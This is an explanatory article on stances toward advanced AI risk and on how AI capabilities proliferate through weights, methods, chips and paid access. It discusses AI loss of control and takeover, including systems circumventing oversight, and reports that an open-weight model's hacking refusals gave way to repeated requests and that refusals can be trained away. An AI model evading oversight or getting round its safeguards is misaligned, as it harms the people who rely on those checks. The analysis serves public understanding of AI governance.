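# Solutionist, quietist and curtailment stances on advanced AI

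## The three stances and who holds them

Solutionism, quietism and curtailment are three broad positions on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Solutionists hold that the dangers are real and that technical work will remove them while development continues. Quietists hold that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown and do not justify special restraint. Advocates of curtailment want governments or companies to slow, cap or stop the development of the most capable systems. Much of the disagreement concerns proliferation, in which more actors become able to possess, build or run a powerful system, because a remedy that one careful company applies does not make the systems of less careful actors safe.

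Analysts use the names to sort arguments, not to label parties, and few people would call themselves quietists. The word "quietist" comes from a seventeenth-century Christian movement that taught passivity before God, and it still suggests someone who does nothing as trouble approaches. "Solutionist" is also unflattering, since critics of the technology industry use it for the habit of treating every social problem as an engineering one. Neither word has to be a criticism when it describes a view on AI.

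### Basic terms

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. Advanced AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at many kinds of work, together with its successors. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

Writers often place artificial general intelligence (AGI) somewhere between the two, but they disagree about where. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, defines AGI in its glossary as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sets a slightly lower threshold, counting systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Two people can therefore agree about what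 a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Whose intentions count is an open question, and the glossary's definition can include those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters because a system that perfectly obeys a criminal is aligned with its user but dangerous to everyone else. Deliberate harm done by a person using AI is called misuse.

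Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some writers define it much more broadly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". On the widest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails has already escaped control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* treats loss of control as a matter of degree and uses a scale from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The lowest level is deviations, which cause harm short of national consequences. Bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but still possible to contain. Strict loss of control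 is maximally severe and permanent. A quietist can expect many deviations, and perhaps one or two cases of bounded loss of control, and still think that fears of strict loss of control are overblown.

Loss of control can be active, where a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, or passive, where people hand over important decisions because their competitors do so or because they have come to trust the system's judgement. Alignment research mainly addresses the active kind and helps much less with the passive kind, because there the system may be working exactly as its makers intended.

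### The stances as answers to three questions

| Stance | Is the danger large? | Can technical work remove it in time? | Should development go on meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutionist | Yes | Yes, or probably | Yes |
| Quietist | No | There is little out of the ordinary to remove | Yes |
| Curtailment | Yes | No, or too doubtful to bet on | Not for the most capable systems, or only more slowly |

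Somebody who puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten thinks it improbable but can still call the danger "large", so knowing whether a person expects the worst is not enough to fill in the first column. "In time" matters as well. An advocate of curtailment may believe that researchers will solve alignment in thirty years but want a halt because he expects superintelligence in five. He could agree with a solutionist on every technical question except the dates.

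The table has no row for people who think the danger is large, expect no technical remedy in time, and still want to keep developing advanced AI. Some of them think a rival will build it if they do not, so stopping would gain nothing. Others would not mind if AI displaced humanity.

### Nearest neighbours

Solutionists are easy to confuse with accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as they can and see delay itself as the harm because it postpones cures and economic growth. The two may support all the same policies while safety work is on schedule, but they differ when it falls behind. Unlike accelerationists, solutionists base their case for continuing on that work succeeding, so clear evidence of failure ought to change their minds.

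Quietism partly overlaps with an exclusive focus on AI's present harms. Critics of these harms write about biased decisions, surveillance, faked recordings or chatbots that encourage compulsive use, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. That opinion is quietist, but the tight, immediate restrictions on AI that they often demand are not. Many other people who work on such harms have no opinion about superintelligence, which is different from rejecting forecasts of it.

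Curtailment concerns whether anyone should build an AI system of a certain power, or how soon. Ordinary product regulation instead assumes that companies will make and sell the product, and sets conditions such as tests, labels and liability for damage. The physicist Anthony Aguirre clearly holds the curtailment stance. The subtitle of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and then turns to what people should build instead, so he opposes one class of systems and leaves room for a great deal of AI.

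Licensing falls on the border between regulating AI and curtailing it. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive the arrival of powerful AI, contrasts requiring a licence before release with letting companies release what they like and holding them responsible for accidents afterwards. A licence that any diligent company can earn is product regulation, but if the regulator refuses it to every system above a given capability, it amounts to a cap.

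### Four positions that go by the name of quietism

People have used "quietism" about AI for at least four beliefs concerning AI takeover, meaning an event in which AI systems take power from humanity for good:

1. Takeover will not happen.
2. Takeover may happen, but it is far off. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped to found Google's deep-learning group, once likened worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.
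3. Takeover will happen and will do people no harm. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expects superior AIs to be interested mainly in one another and to spread into space, where most of the resources are.
4. AI may replace humanity, and that would be acceptable.

The beliefs that AI takeover is impossible, distant or harmless are forecasts that events could refute. They also support the claim that fears of takeover are overblown, meaning greater than the facts warrant. Someone who finds it acceptable for AI to replace humans makes no such claim. They can agree with the most alarmed advocate of curtailment about what will happen and when, but disagree about how bad it would be, which no experiment on an AI system could settle.

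There are two arguments for accepting replacement by AI. One is that scientific discovery matters more than who makes the discoveries. The other is that the successor would be superior. If "superior" only means "able to outcompete us", the same argument would justify accepting replacement by a sufficiently deadly virus. If it means something richer, such as wiser or happier, proponents have to show that the systems that outcompete us would have those qualities.

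The forecast of a harmless takeover also contains an unstated value judgement, though a smaller one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a future in which AIs run the world's government and otherwise leave people to flourish, and they count it as survival. An advocate of curtailment might well call the same future a catastrophe, even if people lived comfortably in it.

### Hard cases

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, clearly fits the quietist definition. Amadori and colleagues cite his estimate of zero for the chance that humanity dies out after losing control of superintelligence.

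The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares the quietists' forecast, but he is not a quietist because he rejects their conclusion that no special restraint is needed. He is a leading doubter of the idea that ever larger language models will turn into AGI, yet he signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month moratorium on large experiments, and he has urged the US Senate to regulate the industry. His views are closer to those of the critics of present harms.

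Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, describe AI as a normal technology. They are quietists by the definition, which still leaves room for substantial policy. They favour resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, over restraints on who may develop AI. Both also appear in the author list of the International AI Safety Report, so a quietist can still think AI risk is worth studying.

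Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25 percent. He agrees with curtailment advocates that the danger is large, but he still builds the systems because he believes safety research can keep up, which makes him a solutionist in practice. In a 2024 interview he described the case for alarm as "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in", and argued that industries yield to government only once people see an emergency. If he or any other laboratory head calls for the whole industry to slow down, that counts towards curtailment even while the building continues, so one person can hold a mixture of stances.

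Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), is the hardest to call a quietist, despite his calm tone. He has written that strong AIs will probably escape human control and that nobody should fear this, even if ordinary people come to matter little or die out. He accepts the forecast that quietists reject. He makes the value judgement just described, which belongs to none of the three stances.

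### Earlier classifications

Other writers had mapped the same disagreement before. Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, sorted people by what they think should be done. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways in which humanity might survive, and Amadori and colleagues sort predictions about what superintelligence would do to the world. The categories match the three stances only roughly:

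| Stance | Strategic perspective | Survival story | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutionist | Prosaic Engineering, Pivotal Engineering | Alignment, oversight | Dominance or replacement |
| Quietist | Skeptical | Mostly technical plateau | Replacement |
| Curtailment | Containing | Cultural plateau | Mostly extinction |

Maas set out fourteen perspectives and left a fifteenth slot open for any he had missed. Prosaic Engineering means improving alignment tools on existing systems and getting laboratories to adopt them. Pivotal Engineering means getting the first AGI right on the only attempt, after which its makers use it to neutralise the risk from unsafe systems. Supporters of Containing want the world to delay AGI or never build it. The scheme shows how many courses of action lie between these, from backing one trustworthy developer to founding a joint international programme.

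However, it covered only one community, people who already worked on the long-term governance of AI, and gave little attention to outsiders. The Skeptical perspective combines the belief that transformative AI is impossible with two beliefs that have little to do with AI: that distant effects deserve no moral priority, and that the future is too uncertain to shape.

A reader commented on Maas's post that he identified with ten of the perspectives, and Maas conceded that the term wrongly suggested choosing only one. Maas himself weakly favored a portfolio that would shift with the facts, and he would switch to Containing if the chance of successful alignment turned out to be extremely low. For somebody with this view, the choice between the solutionist and curtailment stances depends only on how likely alignment is to succeed.

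The survival stories come from denying one of two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. The first fails if the science proves too hard (technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (cultural plateau). The second fails if powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do (oversight). Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat the four as layers of protection, each of which matters only when the earlier ones have failed. Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the chance that each layer holds, given that the ones before it did not. The probability of destruction is then

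(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

If each of the four layers has an even chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each layer a one-in-ten chance of working gets about 66 percent, and a strong optimist who gives each nine in ten gets 0.01 percent. Someone who puts most hope in alignment, with chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, gets 21.6 percent. Someone who puts most hope in a ban, with 0.05, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, gets about 48 percent. The paper has no column for a quietist, but a nine-in-ten chance of a technical plateau and even odds on the other layers would give 1.25 percent.

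The person most optimistic about a ban gives it only a 30 percent chance. But the model's categories are forecasts, whereas curtailment is a recommendation, and a person can think a ban unlikely and still campaign for one. The model also doesn't distinguish systems that turn out harmless by luck from systems that researchers made harmless, so a quietist who expects benign AI falls under the same alignment story as a solutionist who has spent a career on the problem. Because the model covers thousands of years, a ten-year pause, which might be all that a moderate advocate of curtailment wants, would count as a failed plateau.

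According to the paper, preventing accidents, which is the solutionist's daily work, can lower the chance of the ban that the curtailment side hopes for. Suppose a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing happened, nobody bans further work, and some years later a stronger system gets past the technique and destroys everyone. The paper does not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since any one accident may do little to bring about a ban. It suggests that those hoping for a ban should prepare to make use of the accidents that occur.

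Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, so their classification of views comes from the curtailment side. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive military and economic advantage. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, then die out or permanently lose power. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many or most human tasks while states and economies continue in recognisable form.

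The dominance and extinction doctrines differ on whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control. A close question divides solutionists from advocates of curtailment, but solutionists have no category of their own among the three doctrines. Those who think the winner of a race would rule fall under dominance, while those who expect abundance and peace fall under replacement, alongside LeCun, who doubts that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines and acknowledge that many experts hedge between them.

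Believing that AI could cause human extinction does not commit anyone to curtailment. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies continued to develop advanced AI.

None of the three classifications covers in much depth how many people hold powerful systems. The dominance doctrine comes closest, since it depends on who develops such systems first, but its actors are mostly great powers, so a terrorist group running a capable model on its own machines doesn't easily fit. In the survival stories, misuse appears mainly as something a technical plateau would have to rule out.

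## What spreads when AI spreads, and how fast

People who disagree about whether AI is spreading quickly often have different processes in mind. Adoption is the use of AI in firms and daily life. Proliferation is an increase in the number of holders, meaning actors who can run a powerful system and control its safeguards themselves. Someone who pays for a chatbot has adopted AI but is not a holder, because the company that runs it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account.

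AI models can spread much faster than firms adopt them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1, which anyone could download. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but downloading a model takes hours, while a firm that wants to rely on one has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

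A quietist who cites slow adoption and an advocate of curtailment who cites fast proliferation can both be right. Which fact matters depends on the harm. Job losses follow adoption because they require thousands of employers to change how they work, while a cyberattack may need only one competent group with access to the model. Quietists can fairly reply that a criminal gang has to learn how to get useful work out of a model, just as an insurance company does. But the first serious attack comes from whichever criminals learn fastest, while the economy changes only as fast as typical firms do.

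### Trained weights

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, while developers of closed models keep it on their own computers.

Weights give a new holder the most capability for the least effort, because somebody else has already paid for the training. The holder also controls the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when researchers repeated the request a few times. A holder can often remove even firmer refusals with a little further training.

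A model's weights can leave a company through publication or through theft by a hacker, a spy or an employee who believes that everyone should have the technology. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares published weights to a leaked manual for making biological weapons, which people can go on using indefinitely. It argues that publication could be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower. Theft by a state gives the model to one more government, which has cities and an economy to lose, while publication gives it to everyone with suitable hardware, including terrorists.

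### Training methods

A laboratory cannot learn how to build the next model from the weights of the current one. It needs methods for designing the network and for choosing and preparing data, along with many small tricks that keep a long training run from failing. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, had little incentive to reach this finding.

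Fewer organisations can use methods than can use weights, because methods require skilled staff and many chips, but those that can use them gain the ability to keep up on their own. Researchers publish some methods and carry others with them when they change jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe coercion, in which officials in a rival country press a visiting researcher from an American company for secrets before letting the person leave.

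Once a competitor learns an idea, no one can take it back. But secrecy can delay that, and a stolen method becomes less useful as the field advances.

### Computing hardware

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, and a large training run uses many thousands of them. An actor with more chips can train stronger models and run more copies of a model it already has. Running more copies matters for attacks, since a hundred copies can search for weaknesses in a hundred networks at once.

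Chips spread through ordinary sales, smuggling and rental. A buyer may obtain them under a valid licence and then ship them on to a forbidden destination. Renting avoids shipment because the customer uses chips in a data centre abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres elsewhere in Asia have long rented computing capacity to Chinese firms.

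Hardware is the easiest of the four to take back. A data centre can end a rental contract overnight. Inspectors can count chips and look for missing ones. Smuggled chips eventually wear out or fall behind newer ones.

### Paid access

Most people use the strongest models by sending requests to the developer's servers and paying for the answers. They never receive the weights, so the developer can filter requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models to American citizens, Anthropic suspended one of the models, and the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day later. A developer that cuts off its customers cannot control what they switch to.

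Paid access also contributes to the other channels through distillation, in which a laboratory trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model acquires some of the original's skill without anyone stealing a file. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress this way, though several leading ones deny it, as Tom's Hardware notes. Developers can close suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is especially useful for training, but they cannot retrieve answers that customers have already saved.

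### How far open models trail

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests). It found an average lag of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

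For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient. They recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. When they required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

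Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder on public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. A comparison in *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the true lag would be seven or eight months instead of four. This correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

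Cyber capabilities have had closer study. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, against six to ten months for open models that it tested through most of 2025. AISI used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.
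- On a simulated corporate network, an attacker had to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months old and had not been the strongest even when new.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model that made progress through it would not necessarily succeed against a well-guarded company. AISI also warned against extending its results to other capabilities, which matters because some of the most serious fears about misuse concern biological weapons. It did not claim that open models would soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment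 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers an estimate by Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results on particular skills. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days open models took to reach the earlier scores of frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time.

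| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
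| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Days to match an earlier frontier score | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and seven months, but they show no steady trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two use different tests, so the gap may not have widened again. The lag also grows when a strong closed model is released and shrinks when a comparable open one follows.

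According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. This gap is longer than the open-weight lag, and the two are not the same measure, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

New open-weight models also reach some users later than others, because the largest need more powerful computers than most people own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, a capability first developed at one company will after a few months be available to organisations that can rent servers, and perhaps half a year later to hobbyists.

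### How fast training gets cheaper

The lag measures how long the best open model takes to arrive, but not how many groups could build such a model. For that, the important quantity is training efficiency, or how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Published estimates of it differ enormously.

Ho and colleagues, whom Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites, concluded that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months. That works out at 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, and their range of uncertainty runs from about 1.9x to 4.8x. Other estimates put the gain at about 6x, and the highest at 16 to 60x. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million today and that chip prices stay the same. The cost of repeating it would fall to $1 million after about

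- four years at 3x a year
- two and a half years at 6x
- twenty months at 16x
- thirteen or fourteen months at 60x.

A governance regime that limits who can afford a dangerous training run would have four years to work in the slowest case and just over one year in the fastest.

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient depend heavily on which models are compared. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training took some 3.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Three months later DeepSeek published an updated R1 with practically the same index score, 142.2 against 142.0, using about an eighth of the computation. Extrapolated over a year, that difference would imply an absurd gain of several thousandfold. The eightfold difference reflects better methods, but also whatever DeepSeek learned from others and the fact that the first company to reach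 a level rarely does so with the least computation.

The spending gap between laboratories allows a rough estimate of how long it would take to catch up through efficiency gains alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A laboratory with a tenth of the computation would match a frontier model in about two years if efficiency improved 3x a year, in fifteen months at 6x, and in nearly seven months at 60x. The observed lag is shorter than any of these.

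Part of the explanation is that large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, so the gap between individual training runs is smaller than the gap in budgets. Tuning on public benchmarks probably also makes the smaller laboratories look better than they are. Distillation and copied methods may account for much of the rest. Insofar as followers keep up by learning from the leaders' outputs, leaders can lengthen the lag by guarding those outputs, but this will achieve little if followers keep up through efficiency alone.

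Cheap training also undermines some existing rules. Laws in several places apply special duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Kembery points out that a small model with dangerous skills would fall below such thresholds. He cites a forecast by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level will fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. On that trend, training the best model of 2024 would cost as much in 2029 as a family car. He also suggests that frontier models may automate AI research, which would make small models shrink faster. He acknowledges that the forecast may fail because efficiency gains could reach an unknown ceiling.

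### What can slow the spread

Hendrycks and colleagues model their plan on the treaties and export rules that keep uranium, nerve agents and pathogens away from terrorists. The plan targets rogue actors whom threats do not deter, through control over chips, security for weights and research ideas, and safeguards on the models the public can use. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to deny advanced AI to superpowers, which they would restrain by threatening sabotage.

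Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical, scarce and hard to manufacture. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers need a licence that records each chip, its recipient and any later transfer, and that inspectors visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. They would also change the software built into the chips. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, which is enough to identify the country in most cases, and it could shut itself down in a country where it isn't allowed. It could also stop working unless it regularly received new cryptographic authorisation. They concede that such features would not give perfect security and could only supplement export controls.

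Some evidence suggests that chip controls are having an effect. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese entities in late 2026, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months if restrictions on distillation slow Chinese laboratories further. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet support this forecast, although a chip shortage would affect models still in training before released ones. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes, and DeepSeek has begun moving its software to Huawei chips.

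Chip controls do much less to limit the use of models that are already public, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, amounts that export licences will not stop a criminal group from spending.

Protecting model weights involves familiar measures, such as limiting which employees can reach the files, vetting staff and sharing intelligence about hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that can stop well-equipped terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They think protection against the most capable states is implausible, because it could take years and would force American companies to remove many foreign researchers, who would then take their skills elsewhere.

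In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who want governments to prepare an international halt, identify another difficulty. The threat of sabotage can restrain superpowers only if security is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt each other's projects. It is hard to be confident that any company could keep its security within such a narrow range.

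Security measures can't stop developers from publishing their own models, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. They think rivals could agree to it because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of weapons that neither wanted terrorists to have. But the analogy with fissile material is imperfect, because a country that sells a kilogram of enriched uranium loses control of only that kilogram, whereas a country that publishes a model makes it available to everyone.

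Staged access means giving a model first to trusted users and later, or never, to everyone else. A company can check customers' identities, limit sensitive abilities to those with a legitimate need, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to defeat their safeguards before one succeeded. Companies that sell closed models can keep such limits indefinitely, as some do with their strongest hacking models.

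Developers of open-weight models can only delay their spread. In August 2026 Z.ai at first limited its new model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Two weeks may be enough to fix some of the flaws the partners found, but thousands of organisations need much longer to install the fixes.

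| Measure | Weights | Methods | Hardware | Paid access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Published models still run on ordinary rented servers | Ideas still circulate | Slows sales, smuggling and rental, but not domestic chipmaking | Foreign customers can still buy answers |
| Security of weights and secrets | Hinders theft, not publication | Slows leaks, not independent discovery | No effect | Customers can still distil the model |
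| Staged access | Delays publication, then ends | Limits distillation while it lasts | No effect | Gives the developer direct control |

None of these measures can ultimately prevent deliberate publication. Only an agreement among the developers, or a law that binds them, would stop it. Barnett and Scher expect open release of highly capable models to happen by default if governments continue to regulate lightly.

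### Four questions for each stance

How much these facts matter depends on the answers to four further questions, and solutionists, quietists and advocates of curtailment answer them differently:

1. **How fast does a capability reach new holders?** A lag of four months leaves little time for a technical remedy to mature, while a lag of several years might leave enough.
2. **How stoppable is the spread?** A person may think it very fast and still believe that controls on chips or publication could slow it, or think it slow but unstoppable.
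3. **How harmful is each new holder?** This depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with the tools otherwise available. If a model adds little to a textbook and a search engine, a million holders may be tolerable, but if it lets an amateur make a pandemic virus, ten may be too many.
4. **How well do defenders keep up?** Defence requires adoption. A hospital is safer from AI-assisted hackers only after its staff have installed the repairs that AI helped to write, so the slow adoption that reassures quietists about jobs could leave the hospital exposed.

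## How the number of holders changes the risk

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous AI system has some chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in a given year, whether through an attack, an accident or a loss of control. The chance that this holder gets through the year without one is 1 − *p*. If *n* holders act independently, the chance that all of them get through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

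1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

Nobody has measured *p* for advanced AI, so every number in the formula below is illustrative and only comparisons between the results are meaningful. With *p* = 0.1% and *T* = 10, the chance of catastrophe is 3.9% with 4 holders and 86.5% with 200.

The formula predates the current debate about AI. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used it to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. He assumed, as the formula does, that *n* and *p* stay constant and that survival ends with the first catastrophe. The median survival time is then roughly 0.7/(*np*) years, or about three and a half years for the 200 holders above and 173 years for the 4 holders.

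Sotos counted only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it. By that standard he put *n* for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the general design of a bomb is no secret. Likewise, someone who has downloaded a capable AI model but has no laboratory, no money and no wish to hurt anybody should either not count towards *n* or have a *p* close to zero.

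### The three stances in the formula

| Setting (all figures illustrative) | Holders and yearly chance each | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 200 at 0.1% | 86.5% |
| Solutionist | 190 at 0.001%, 10 at 0.1% | 11.2% |
| Quietist | 200 at 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| Curtailment, limit holds | 4 at 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Curtailment, three holders evade it | 4 at 0.1%, 3 at 1% | about 29% |

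In the solutionist setting, researchers find a fix that cuts *p* a hundredfold, and 95 percent of the 200 holders adopt it. The ten who don't account for about 84 percent of the remaining hazard. Making the fix perfect would lower the total risk only from 11.2 to 9.5 percent, while raising adoption to 99 percent would lower it to 3.9 percent. So once a fix is good, getting the last holders to use it matters more than improving it. For a poor fix, improvement matters more, because a fix that cuts *p* only tenfold leaves the risk at 18 percent even when everyone adopts it.

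The ten might also be worse than average, since holders who refuse a safety measure may be careless or may want what it prevents. If their *p* is 1% instead of 0.1%, the solutionist's figure rises from 11.2% to 64%.

Curtailment has the same weakness. Three covert holders who were no more dangerous than the licensed ones would raise the risk from 3.9 to 6.8 percent. If they were ten times as dangerous, because they work in secret, skip tests or have hostile aims, the risk would be 29 percent. That is still far below the 86.5 percent risk in a world with 200 holders and no remedy. A ban that some people evade may be worth having, but its value depends on how dangerous the evaders are.

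A ban can also fail by expiring. If a limit of 4 holders lasts five years and there are then 200 holders for the next five, the ten-year risk is 64 percent. Delay alone does little to reduce the risk here, so the case for it depends on what people do with the time.

The quietist setting looks safest by a wide margin, but that depends on both a tiny *p* and a limited *n*. With 200,000 holders at the quietist's *p*, the risk is back at 86.5 percent. Open-weight models reach ordinary computers quickly, so a quietist can't rely on *n* staying small. The quietist's better reply is that nearly all the additional holders are harmless and the few who aren't gain little from the model.

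### The unilateralist's curse

The number of holders depends partly on the holders themselves, because any of them can publish its weights without the others' consent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model decisions of this kind in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each of *N* agents can take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall. Nobody knows the action's true value, *V*\*, and each agent's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each agent has some chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is the same formula, except that *p* is now the chance of an honest mistake.

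For example, let *V*\* be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. None of them is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the action happens even if only the most optimistic one wants it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough.

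The curse makes a cap of four holders unstable under curtailment. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the four has a 5 percent chance every year of deciding that the world would be better off if it published its weights. The chance that at least one publishes within ten years would then be 87 percent. That is probably too high, since the same people would be weighing the same arguments each year and their decisions would not be independent. But a company with a commercial reason to publish would do so more often than the well-meaning agents in the model.

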